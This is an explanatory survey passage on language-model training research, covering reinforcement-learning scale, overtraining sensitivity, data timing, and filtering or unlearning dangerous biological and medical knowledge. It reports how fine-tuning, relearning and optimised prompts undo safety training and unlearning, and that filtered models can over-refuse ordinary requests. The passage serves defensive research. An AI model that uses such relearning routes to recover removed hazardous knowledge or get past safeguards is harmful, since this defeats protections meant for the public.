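Coding agents do long tasks of this kind. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model for the company's programming tool, built from Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion weights. Cursor continued pre-training it on code, then ran reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks. On tasks kept out of training, both the average score and the best score among K attempts rose throughout the reinforcement learning run. Cursor concludes that this run improved the model's coverage of correct solutions as well as its reliability.

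This is the strongest evidence from a model of commercial size against a fixed limit. Cursor never trained on the same task twice, which avoids the repetition in the 2,000-problem run, and it used harder tasks more often in the later stages. How much the result counts against Yue and colleagues depends on K, the number of attempts allowed per problem, because their trained models also beat the base models when K was small. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), more reinforcement learning kept raising pass@1, but pass@16 stayed nearly flat for the larger models and sometimes fell slightly.

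Other results suggest that the narrowing depends on the training setup. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) mixed midtraining data into reinforcement learning instead of running the two stages in turn. On logic puzzles, the mixture achieved higher accuracy and coverage at small and large compute budgets, but separate stages sometimes did better at medium budgets.

*Budget Internalization* (2026) found a similar crossing when it varied the length of an answer instead of the number of attempts. One model trained with a limit of 8,000 tokens gained 41.3 points at that limit, but with 64,000 tokens it scored 22.3 points below the model it started from, because it had learned to stop early. Training on easier problems, which the model could usually finish within the limit, preserved its ability to benefit from longer answers.

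Together, these results don't support a general rule that reinforcement learning only brings out what the base model could already do. In the 2025 experiments, short runs on a limited set of problems added little coverage to fairly small models. Longer runs with fresh problems of suitable difficulty can apparently add more, mostly by combining and strengthening steps the model learned in pre-training.

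### More compute than pre-training

Reinforcement learning runs have also grown enormously. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, compared the processor time that three developers spent on each stage:

| Model | Pre-training, GPU-hours | Reinforcement learning, GPU-hours | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | about 5% |
| Reflection AI's Beam (October 2026) | under 4.1 million | about 7.1 million | over 1.7 times |
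| Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling 2 Small (November 2026) | about 0.11 million | about 0.44 million | about 4 times |

Lambert had to estimate the last ratio because the company did not say how many processors it used for pre-training. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) attributes the model's gains partly to "a large, unified RL run" and partly to more efficient pre-training, which would also raise the ratio. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5*, about the predecessor of Composer 2, reports that post-training used more compute than pre-training the base model.

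The largest developers disclose less. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of improvement came from post-training alone. Lambert also reproduces a SemiAnalysis estimate in which pre-training falls from 67% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while post-training rises from 5% to 55%.

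Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes four weeks of reinforcement learning with over 100 million attempts, and scores that were still improving as compute increased. By comparison, the 450-step run by Yue and colleagues made about 460,000 attempts. A run as large as Beam's is more likely to find correct answers that the base model rarely produces. An answer with a one-in-a-million chance per attempt would appear about a hundred times, and each time it earned a reward, it would become more likely to appear again.

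However, GPU-hours overstate how much the model learns from reinforcement learning. Much of that time is spent generating attempts, and reinforcement learning accounts for a smaller share of the arithmetic operations than of the GPU-hours. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* argues that reinforcement learning also yields far less information than next-token prediction for the same compute. If each reward only marked an attempt as right or wrong, 100 million attempts would supply at most 100 million bits, or 12.5 megabytes, whereas Beam's pre-training corpus had 23.8 trillion tokens.

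Even so, results from light fine-tuning may not carry over to training on Beam's scale. The small networks that kept their old counting ability under a thin wrapper, and the chat models that lost their safety training after a few hundred examples, had far less post-training than Beam. A run of 100 million attempts could establish new behaviour much more firmly, but only where the reward distinguishes good answers from bad ones.

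## How the length of pre-training and the timing of data affect later training

Developers now pre-train models on far more text than is optimal for a fixed amount of compute. A widely used estimate from 2022 put the best ratio at roughly 20 tokens per weight, but Meta trained the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per weight. The extra training improves small models, which are cheap to run. Most of the experiments so far found that it also makes a model easier to damage, though one might expect it to make the model's behavior harder to change.

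### Catastrophic overtraining

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), Springer, Goyal and colleagues compared versions of OLMo-1B, an early Allen Institute model with about a billion weights, saved at different points in its pre-training. They fine-tuned each version on Anthropic-HH, a dataset for training helpful and harmless assistants, using the best learning rate for each. Before fine-tuning, the versions with more pre-training did better on every task. After fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower than the version trained on 2.3 trillion on AlpacaEval, which rates answers to instructions, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of school science questions. The 3-trillion-token version performed about as well as one trained on 1.5 trillion.

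Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining, though the loss was only two or three percent. They didn't find it in a model with 7 billion weights pre-trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 tokens per weight. The decline in the smaller model began at around 2,500 tokens per weight. If the decline depends on this ratio, which these experiments do not establish, the larger model would need over 17 trillion tokens to show it.

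The overtrained models could still learn new tasks. When the researchers fine-tuned OLMo-1B to answer questions about images, the versions with more pre-training learned the task better, but they also lost more of their general abilities as their weights changed.

More pre-training can help a model learn from fine-tuning. In *Amuro & Char*, Sun and Dredze (2024) took versions of OLMo-1B saved at different points in pre-training and fine-tuned them on 6,000 examples of one task at a time. On one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the base model made no progress during pre-training, yet later versions did better after fine-tuning, until the gains levelled off at around 424,000 pre-training steps. Pre-training had apparently taught the model something useful that did not improve its performance until fine-tuning. This result concerns only the task used for fine-tuning,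 whereas much of the damage from overtraining is to other tasks.

### Why the weights become more sensitive

To study the cause, Springer and colleagues pre-trained small models of 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models with more pre-training. As pre-training continued, the noisy model improved at first because the base model's gains exceeded the added damage from noise. Later the added damage was larger, and the noisy model got worse. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect. A lower rate reduced the damage, but on some tasks it was too low for the model to learn well.

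They also proved that this happens in a very simple network, which multiplies its input by two matrices. Such a network learns the components of its task in order of size, starting with the largest. Learning a component of size σ reduces the squared error by σ². It also enlarges the weights that the noise disturbs, which adds about 2dγ²σ to the error, where d is the number of rows in each matrix and γ is the size of the noise. For the noisy network, the net effect is therefore

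change in error ≈ σ × (2dγ² − σ)

With d = 100 rows and noise γ = 0.05, 2dγ² is 0.5. Learning a component of size 2 reduces the noisy network's error by 3, but learning one of size 0.2 increases it by 0.06. Long pre-training keeps adding small components, which reduce error only while the weights are undisturbed.

In a real network, the damage depends on the curvature of the loss. At the end of pre-training the slope is close to zero, so moving the weights a distance s raises the pre-training loss by about ½κs², where κ is the curvature in the direction of the move. The damage is therefore proportional to the curvature and to the square of the distance.

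In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) attribute the higher curvature to developers lowering the learning rate during pre-training. On a simple curve with curvature κ, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηκ, where η is the learning rate. If κ is greater than 2/η, the steps overshoot by more each time, so training cannot settle there. Lowering the rate from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore raises this limit on curvature from 20 to 200. Nobody has proved that large language models follow this rule, although several studies have found signs of it.

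This complicates the OLMo-1B comparison, because the learning rate was also lower when the Allen Institute saved the later versions. But the final rate cannot be the whole explanation. Springer and colleagues lowered the rate to zero in all their small models and still found that sensitivity grew with the number of tokens, although the longer runs also spent more steps at low rates.

Rofin and colleagues describe overtrained models as quicker to learn new features and to forget old ones. This might also explain an earlier result on elasticity, in which versions of TinyLlama with more pre-training lost newly trained behaviour faster when they were then trained against it. A model that responds strongly to any training would lose that behaviour quickly even if nothing drew it back to its pre-trained state.

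The learning rate also affects how much fine-tuning changes a model. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models of about a billion weights at different rates. Among versions with the same loss on the fine-tuning data, those trained at higher rates had lost more general ability, and their internal activity had moved further from the base model's.

Developers can also make the base model less sensitive. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, used a method that moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This steers training towards flatter regions of the loss but roughly doubles the computation per step. They therefore used it only for the final 50 billion tokens, on a one-billion-weight OLMo 2 model already trained on 4 trillion. After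 fine-tuning on mathematics, this model lost 31% less of its general ability than one that had the usual midtraining. In smaller models, a higher peak learning rate and a shorter final decay also reduced forgetting, even when they made the base model worse.

*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trade-off for weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every training step. Some base models trained with more weight decay scored worse before fine-tuning but better after it. A developer who chooses a base model by its benchmark scores may therefore pick one that performs worse after fine-tuning.

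### Early exposure to the target data

The timing of the data also affects which abilities survive later fine-tuning. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) studied a common situation with three stages. A developer pre-trains a model on general text, then trains it on a smaller dataset to give it a particular ability. Someone else later fine-tunes it for another purpose, which may destroy that ability.

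Most of the models had 135 million weights and were pre-trained on about 10 billion tokens of general data. The smaller dataset contained either music-related text or instructions with answers. In some runs, the researchers also mixed up to one full pass of this dataset into pre-training. They then trained every model on it until the model stopped improving. The later fine-tuning used 200 million tokens of chemistry, music or instructions.

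After this second stage, the models with and without early exposure were about equally good at music, so a test at the end of the developer's own training would not have revealed the benefit of early exposure. But after fine-tuning on chemistry, the models that had seen more of the music data during pre-training were better at music. Across all four combinations of datasets, early exposure gave better trade-offs between the ability the developer had taught and both the new task and general text prediction. The pattern was similar in a model with a billion weights.

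The models with early exposure had seen the music data more often in total, which could explain the benefit. Feng and colleagues therefore ran another experiment in which every model saw the music data exactly once, divided in different proportions between pre-training and the second stage. The more of the data they moved into pre-training, the worse the model was at music immediately after the second stage, but the better it was after the chemistry fine-tuning. They conclude that the best division lies between the two extremes, which is clearest for a developer who cares about performance both before and after the chemistry fine-tuning.

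They offer a theorem about why early exposure helps, using the same kind of two-matrix network as Springer and colleagues. Some components of the developer's task are specialised, meaning that neither general text nor the later fine-tuning data involve them. Others are shared, but the three tasks need different values for them. The argument has three steps:

1. If a specialised component has size β and a fraction α of the pre-training data comes from the developer's task, the component has an effective size of αβ during pre-training. The network learns it if αβ is large enough. With β = 50, a share of 2% gives an effective size of 1, while a share of zero always gives zero.
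2. A component that is missing after pre-training stays missing. Each matrix's gradient is proportional to the other matrix's entry, so if both entries are zero, neither moves. The second stage must then reduce its loss by changing the shared components.
3. The later fine-tuning overwrites the shared components, but its gradient on the specialised ones is zero. The network without early exposure therefore loses at least as much of the developer's task as the network with it.

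The second step depends heavily on the simplified network. Boursier and Flammarion's result, described earlier, shows that fine-tuning can learn a missing feature from a tiny random unit, and real networks have many such units. The third step assumes that the later data have no effect on the specialised components, which is unlikely for two datasets in the same language. The theorem offers a plausible mechanism, but the experiments are the main evidence.

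The experiments measured loss on held-out text because models this small score close to chance on most tests. The last stage used only supervised fine-tuning, so it is unknown whether early exposure protects an ability from reinforcement learning.

### Mixing a specialised dataset into pre-training

Early exposure may also help a developer who does not expect anyone to fine-tune the model again. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, Baek, Monti and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models with a billion weights on 200 billion tokens of mostly general text. One of three specialised datasets, on music, chemistry or mathematical proofs, made up 0% to 5% of the tokens. Each dataset had about 300 million tokens, so a 5% share repeated it about 33 times. They then fine-tuned each model on the same specialised dataset until its loss on held-out examples stopped falling. The study comes from DatologyAI, which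 sells data curation and so benefits if customers believe the pre-training mixture matters.

| Dataset | Reduction in loss after fine-tuning | Saving in pre-training tokens | Share of the gap to a 3-billion-weight model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 2.0% | 1.75 times fewer | 81% |
| Mathematical proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times fewer | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times fewer | 23% |

The reductions in loss are small. The other two columns look more impressive because loss falls slowly as developers add tokens or weights, so getting even a small reduction that way takes many more of them. Accuracy on related tests rose by up to six percentage points in mathematics and four in music. The models with early exposure also forgot less general text during fine-tuning, because they started closer to the target and needed less of it.

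Repeating the specialised data did less harm during pre-training than during fine-tuning, where the models began to overfit after about five passes. During pre-training, the surrounding general text apparently kept the model from memorising the specialised examples. When music made up 10% of the data, the model still began to overfit after roughly 70 billion tokens. Baek and colleagues predicted that point from runs with smaller shares by treating the loss on new examples as the sum of a training loss that falls with more tokens and an overfitting gap that grows.

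Adding a small dataset early in pre-training could be harmful. With 30 million tokens of music, the model did better when the researchers added the data only in the last 20 billion tokens of pre-training, at a share of 1%. That run used about 200 million music tokens, counting repeats, the same number as a 0.1% share throughout pre-training, so the number of repetitions can't fully explain the difference. With 3 million tokens, the model overfit even when the data was added late.

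### Replay during fine-tuning

Developers usually mix pre-training data into fine-tuning, a practice called replay, to protect a model's old abilities. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that replay can also improve performance on the new task. They trained models with 150 million weights on 4 billion tokens, including 4 million tokens of target data (code, mathematics or instructions). Replaying general web text during fine-tuning reduced the loss on the target data. Without replay, fine-tuning would have needed 1.87 times as much target data to do equally well on instructions, 1.49 times as much on mathematics and 1.09 times as much on code. Replay may help by reducing overfitting to a small dataset and by making the first few steps of fine-tuning more stable.

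They then moved some of the target data into the earlier stage as well. These runs used a single learning-rate schedule for both stages, as in midtraining. The table shows how much more target data a run without replay or early exposure would have needed to match them.

| Target data | Replay only | Best combination of replay and early exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 1.53 times | 1.53 times |
| Mathematics | 1.85 times | 2.49 times |
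| Instructions | 2.06 times | 4.80 times |

Measured on a logarithmic scale, replay alone achieved all of the possible gain for code, 67% of it for mathematics and 46% for instructions. Replay helped less when the model had seen much of the target data early, and it did not help when three quarters of the code was in the first stage.

These results partly conflict with those of Baek and colleagues, who found that replaying 10% or 20% general text could not make up for a lack of early music data. They also found that early exposure helps most when the target is unlike general web text. In Kotha and Liang's experiments, code was the least like the general text and gained nothing from early exposure, while instructions were the most like it and gained the most. The two studies used models and datasets of very different sizes, so neither pattern is a safe general rule.

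The learning-rate schedule had a larger effect than replay. Even without replay or early exposure, training on a single schedule was 2.8 to 9.9 times as data-efficient as ordinary fine-tuning, which restarts from a model whose learning rate has already decayed. This fits the finding that decay leaves the weights in a more sensitive region. Kotha and Liang ask developers to release versions saved before the final decay, because these are more useful for further training.

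Replay also worked in larger models that the researchers could only fine-tune. It raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model by up to 4.5% on web navigation and 2% on questions in Basque.

### Feedback throughout pre-training

Music and chemistry add to what a model knows, but developers often want to remove a behaviour, such as writing insults. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) compared feedback given throughout pre-training with feedback given only towards the end. Their models had 124 million weights and trained on 3.3 billion tokens. In the method that worked best overall, an automatic classifier scored every sentence, and the researchers put a marker for acceptable or unacceptable text in front of it. The model still learned from the offensive sentences, but it associated them with the "unacceptable" marker.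 When the researchers used the model, they started its text with the "acceptable" marker.

Feedback throughout pre-training reduced the average toxicity score from 0.0141 with ordinary pre-training to 0.0011. Starting the feedback later worked less well. The score for how often models produced personal information was 0.0013 with feedback throughout, 0.0018 with feedback on the last half of the data, and 0.0023 with feedback on the last tenth. Early feedback also made the model more resistant to prompts designed to extract such information. The model with late feedback did as badly after one round of these attacks as the model with feedback throughout did after ten.

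The researchers described late feedback as an attempt to make a model unlearn undesirable behaviour it had already learned. But the models that received feedback late also received less of it, so the experiment does not separate the effects of timing and quantity. Even the last tenth of training was a much larger share than most fine-tuning used at the time. Today's models are thousands of times larger, and this comparison is mainly of historical interest.

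### When to begin safety training

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, varied when they introduced safety data to a larger model, which had 1.7 billion weights and was pre-trained on 600 billion tokens. The data included harmful web pages rewritten to explain the danger, and harmful requests paired with refusals. In some runs they also inserted a special marker into harmful text. They added this material from the start, after 20% of pre-training, after 60%, or never. Until they added it, the model saw only safe text.

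The best starting point depended on how the model generated its answers. With ordinary sampling, starting after 20% or 60% produced the safest base models, and training on safe text alone produced the least safe. After further fine-tuning on harmless mathematics problems, which can weaken safety training, starting at 20% worked best. With a search method that writes several continuations at once and discards those most likely to lead to the marker for harmful text, starting at the beginning usually worked best. This is probably because the model had longer to learn what the marker meant. The exception was attacks with specially optimised prompts, which the models that started at 20% or 60% resisted better.

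Introducing safety data early did not noticeably harm general ability. The average score on seven tests was 37.2% with safety data from the start and 36.1% with none.

Runs that introduced safety data earlier saw more of it, so this study also mixes timing with quantity. Sam and colleagues point out that more safety data did not always make the model safer, which suggests that timing has some effect of its own. But they measured the spread in safety scores by repeated sampling, without repeating the pre-training, so small differences between starting points could be due to chance. Their results do not support the claim that introducing safety data earlier is always better.

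### Planning for a known or unknown target

A developer who knows the target before pre-training can mix a few percent of relevant data into the corpus and save some for a final stage. The share should be smaller for a long run, to limit repetition, and a dataset of a few tens of millions of tokens probably belongs near the end. Testing the finished model after some unrelated fine-tuning is useful, because its initial scores may not show how well the new ability will last.

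A developer who learns of the target later has fewer options, but can still recover part of the benefit. If a version saved before the final learning-rate decay is available, it is the best starting point, with the new data added in midtraining. Some researchers have inserted documents about AI at this stage. If only the finished model is available, replay and a low learning rate are easy precautions. Feng and colleagues found that replay and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, also helped the model retain the developer's additions through later fine-tuning, although replay helped less in the larger model.

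These gains alone would rarely justify pre-training again. Baek and colleagues estimate that pre-training a specialised model with 1 billion weights becomes cheaper than fine-tuning an existing one with 3 billion only after about a trillion tokens of use. Durability may be a better reason to pre-train again, especially for a developer who releases the weights and cannot control what others do with them.

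## Removing dangerous knowledge: filtered corpora and unlearning

Knowledge that lasts through later training is a problem when it is dangerous. The virology that helps a model explain vaccines could also help someone make a weapon. A company that runs a model on its own servers can screen requests and answers, but anyone who downloads the weights can remove the screens and fine-tune away the refusals. A developer who releases weights may therefore want a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge. The developer can leave the subject out of the training corpus, or train on everything and then try to remove the knowledge, which researchers call unlearning.

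Unlearning takes much less compute than retraining on a filtered corpus, because it starts from a finished model. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training update on texts about the subject, so the model predicts them worse. Ordinary training on other texts protects its remaining abilities. A widely used alternative, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), pushes the model's internal activations on the target texts towards a random direction. Both methods lower the model's scores on questions about the subject, but the knowledge could be either gone or only hidden.

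### Hidden or removed?

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) proposed a strict definition, under which unlearning has removed a fact if the weights would be the same had the fact been different. After perfect unlearning, nobody could tell from the weights whether the model had learned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949.

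To approximate this test, they made an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 unlearn sets of unrelated facts, such as the years of major events in the twentieth century. They then retrained it on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. Knowing the year of one event barely helps in guessing the year of another, so correct answers to the remaining questions had to come from information still in the weights. The model regained at least 88% of its original accuracy with every unlearning method they tried. Facts they taught the model by fine-tuning were harder to recover than facts from pre-training, so tests that use such facts may make unlearning look more effective than it is.

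A toy model shows how training on some facts can bring back others. Suppose a network stores the answers to 100 questions as numbers w₁ to w₁₀₀, all equal to 1, and each output is the stored number multiplied by a shared number g, also 1. Setting g to zero makes every output zero but leaves the stored numbers unchanged. Training on the first question alone by gradient descent until its output returns to 1 raises g to about 0.79, so the other 99 outputs also rise to 0.79. In a network that never learned the answers, every w is zero. Training on the first question raises w₁ but leaves the other 99 outputs at zero, so each answer needs its own examples. Suppression through a shared change, like the wrapper in the small counting networks, is quick to undo for the same reason.

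Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that a model can quickly relearn what was removed even when its outputs nearly match those of a model that never learned it. They pre-trained one model with 100 million weights on English and Korean, and a second on only the English half. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions on both languages until the two were nearly indistinguishable. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A network that started from random weights and copied the same predictions learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Since all three models had given almost the same outputs, the difference in learning speed had to come from their weights. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* also found signs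 that unlearned models often work by different internal mechanisms from models retrained without the data.

This suggests a compromise between unlearning and retraining. Lee and colleagues first suppressed the knowledge, then damaged the weights by shrinking them and adding random noise, and finally trained the damaged model to copy the suppressed one. More damage removes more of the hidden knowledge but takes more training to repair. At the strongest setting, the result resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the compute, which is still a great deal for a large model. The method needed labels for only 0.01% of the pre-training data.

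### Filtering biology out of the corpus

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested filtering on biology related to biological weapons. It measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote as a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

Their filter had two stages. A language model drew up a list of key terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject, and a simple text search looked for them in every document of the corpus. About 92% of documents passed because they contained too few of the terms. A small classifier could then review the rest and return the harmless ones. Running the classifier took an estimated 0.83% of the computation used to train the model, and the whole filtering process took about a day and a half on 80 processors.

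O'Brien and colleagues pre-trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens, then midtrained them on 50 billion more. One model trained on unfiltered data. For another, they removed every document the term search flagged, which was 8.4% of pre-training documents and 9.4% of midtraining documents. For a third, they also used the classifier during midtraining, which reduced the share of documents removed at that stage to 5%.

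A model can get 46% of WMDP-Bio questions right just by choosing the longest answer, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a second test that scored each possible answer separately so that the model could not compare them, and the filtered models did no better than chance. On multiple-choice questions, the filtered models did worse than the unfiltered model, as intended, but better than models treated with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity on the target texts. Filtering caused no visible loss on tests of common sense, reading or 53 school and university subjects outside the filtered area.

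Earlier safeguards added in post-training usually fail within a few hundred steps of further training on the subject. The filtered models substantially resisted such training for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the post-training methods withstood. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not change the filtered models' scores on the biology questions.

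O'Brien and colleagues admit that 300 million tokens is not much. Someone who can run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can usually run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good training text to be the bigger obstacle, because the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous material would be harder to obtain.

The size of filtering's advantage over unlearning depends on the measure. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) removed biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia, then counted how many tokens of biology it needed to predict biology text as well as an unfiltered model. It needed 13 million after RMU and 85 million after filtering. In a similar test on medical text with a 1.8-billion-weight model, Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that filtering whole documents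 lasted only 1.5 times as long as RMU. Filtering was more durable in all three studies, but the tenfold advantage does not hold in general.

### What filtering misses

A filtered model can still use what it reads in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, so it complements filtering. However, no combination of defenses they tested withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. The ability to use supplied text could be useful to a company that keeps its weights private, because the company could connect a filtered model to a restricted database only for users it trusts.

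Replacing the removed information with false information did not help either. The researchers had a language model rewrite the biology documents with errors and added these versions to the midtraining data. The trained model's scores on the biology questions often rose instead of falling, perhaps because the documents still taught it the subject's vocabulary. Slocum and colleagues succeeded with false documents that all described one consistent world, whereas these errors were not consistent with one another.

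Filters also miss some dangerous documents and remove harmless ones. According to Shilov and colleagues, the *Deep Ignorance* filter finds 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of what it flags is relevant. If a corpus contained a million relevant documents, such a filter would miss 20,000 of them.

A document can be harmless except for a few sentences, so Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens, replacing each with a neutral marker. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the neighbouring subject of biology, in models of 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. For the same loss of medical ability, removing tokens preserved more ability in biology than removing documents. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering.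 Both methods worked better, relative to an unfiltered model, as the models grew.

Filtering a subject out of the training data can make it easier to teach a model to refuse questions about that subject. After refusal training, Rathi and Radford's token-filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, but did not refuse noticeably more ordinary requests. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that a model only needs to separate familiar text from unfamiliar text to refuse questions about a missing subject. The token-filtered model was much worse at telling one branch of medicine from another.

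Filtering works less well on habits than on technical knowledge. After safety training, models pre-trained without toxic text are sometimes easier to prompt into harmful answers than models pre-trained with it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because being rude or complying with a harmful request requires no precise knowledge, whereas a scientific fact may appear in only a small part of the corpus. Results for technical subjects are therefore a poor guide to what would happen if a developer filtered out text about AI systems.

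Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, also cite a negative result for knowledge, in which one team found that a filter it applied to OpenAI's open model gpt-oss was ineffective. Developers publish so little about their filters that it is hard to tell why it failed. The approach has been tried outside academia too. In 2025, Anthropic experimented with removing information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from its pre-training data.

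The most basic limit of filtering is that it has to come before training. Casper and colleagues note that a developer may discover a filter's mistakes only at the end of a long run, and may then have to retrain from scratch. If developers learn that a subject is dangerous only after the model is finished, their only choices are suppression, which is fragile, and another pre-training run.

### Suppressing a subject during pre-training

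Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with gradient ascent. Like Rathi and Radford, they used medicine as the target. They ranked the documents of a web corpus by medical content and removed the highest-ranked ones, amounting to 20% of all tokens. They then used the most medical quarter of this removed text as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model took one step that made it worse at predicting them. In simplified form, with L as the loss on the medical text, η as the current learning rate and c as a multiplier of three or five, this step is

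new weights = old weights + c × η × gradient of L

Gradient ascent on a finished model tends to damage its general abilities. Here, ordinary pre-training continues between the suppression steps and can repair much of the damage, but the pre-training data contains little medical text that the model could relearn medicine from.

Glarou and Jaggi trained models of four sizes, with about 20 tokens per weight. They then fine-tuned each model on biomedical text from PubMed and counted the tokens it needed to reach the same loss on new PubMed text as a model pre-trained without filtering. The table gives these counts in millions of tokens.

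| Weights | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | DETER | DETER relative to filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 | 3 times |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 4 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 | 14 times |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 | 20 times |

DETER provided more than twice the resistance of filtering alone at every model size, and its advantage grew as the models got larger. It had little effect on performance on general text, but it reduced performance on biology more than filtering alone did, especially in the smallest model.

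Every model reached the threshold, and even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of what the largest model saw in pre-training. These counts are based on loss on PubMed articles, so they are not comparable with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, which measured correct answers to questions. PubMed articles share a style and vocabulary that a model can pick up quickly, so a model might match the loss without having learned much medicine. On medical questions, the two largest DETER models were still worse than the filtered ones at the end of a longer round of fine-tuning. Glarou and Jaggi pre-trained each model only once, so some of the variation between sizes could be due to chance.

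They also varied when suppression began, keeping the number of suppression steps the same. In the 521-million-weight model, starting after 60% of pre-training raised the resistance from 14 times that of filtering to 16 times, but did more harm to biology. Smaller models gained relatively more from a late start. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that a model may need to learn to represent medicine separately from other subjects before training can suppress it selectively.

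### Knowledge in removable parts

Filtering dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data withholds it from every user, including a vaccine laboratory that may need it. Separate models for different users would solve this, but each would need its own pre-training run. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tried to get the same result from a single run with a method they call GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules).

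They added a small module for each restricted subject to every layer of the network, next to the main component that all text uses. If E₁ is the main component, E₂ to E₅ are the modules for four subjects, and each m is 1 when a part is on and 0 when it is off, the layer computes

output = E₁(input) + m₂E₂(input) + … + m₅E₅(input)

When the model trains on virology text, the virology module is on and always learns from it. The shared weights learn from that text only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). On general text, a random module is sometimes on too, so that general ability does not depend on which modules are present. To remove virology from the finished model, the developer deletes the virology module.

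The main experiment used models with 800 million weights, trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, a rare programming language. GRAM came close to matching five separately filtered models, using a fifth of their total training compute. Roland and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on about half a million tokens of the removed subjects. GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering did, while a model that had gone through unlearning recovered most of what it had lost. Roland and colleagues expect that fine-tuning on more text would partly restore the knowledge even in filtered models.

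GRAM performed much like a filtered model at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights. As size increased, both fell further behind an unfiltered model on the removed subject. However, Roland and colleagues point out that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones.

GRAM removed restricted knowledge better than filtering did when half of the training data had no labels. An ordinary filter lets unlabelled virology through as general text, while GRAM trained on unlabelled text with every module on. After the modules for the restricted subjects were removed, GRAM predicted text in those subjects as well as the unfiltered model did 60% of the way through its training. The filtered model did as well as the unfiltered model at 85%. GRAM probably did better because a module already specialised in virology absorbs most of what is learned from further virology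 text. Shilov and colleagues saw this in an earlier version of the method, where unlabelled text on the target subject mainly changed the weights reserved for it. However, the missing labels in the GRAM experiment were spread at random, whereas a real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of document.

A simpler method did almost as well when all the labels were present. Roland and colleagues pre-trained a model on general text alone and then trained a separate LoRA for each subject. A short later stage of training could therefore add a subject left out of pre-training, although unlearning could not reliably remove a subject that pre-training had included. However, the amounts of specialist text were small, which favours LoRA. The LoRAs also interfered with one another when several were on at once, whereas GRAM's modules could be combined freely, giving 16 possible versions of one model.

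Other 2026 designs also require developers to plan removal in advance. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes billion-weight models from which a developer can later remove individual data sources, but it tested only the removal of sources defined before pre-training. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes moving hazardous knowledge into extra components that a developer deletes before releasing the weights.

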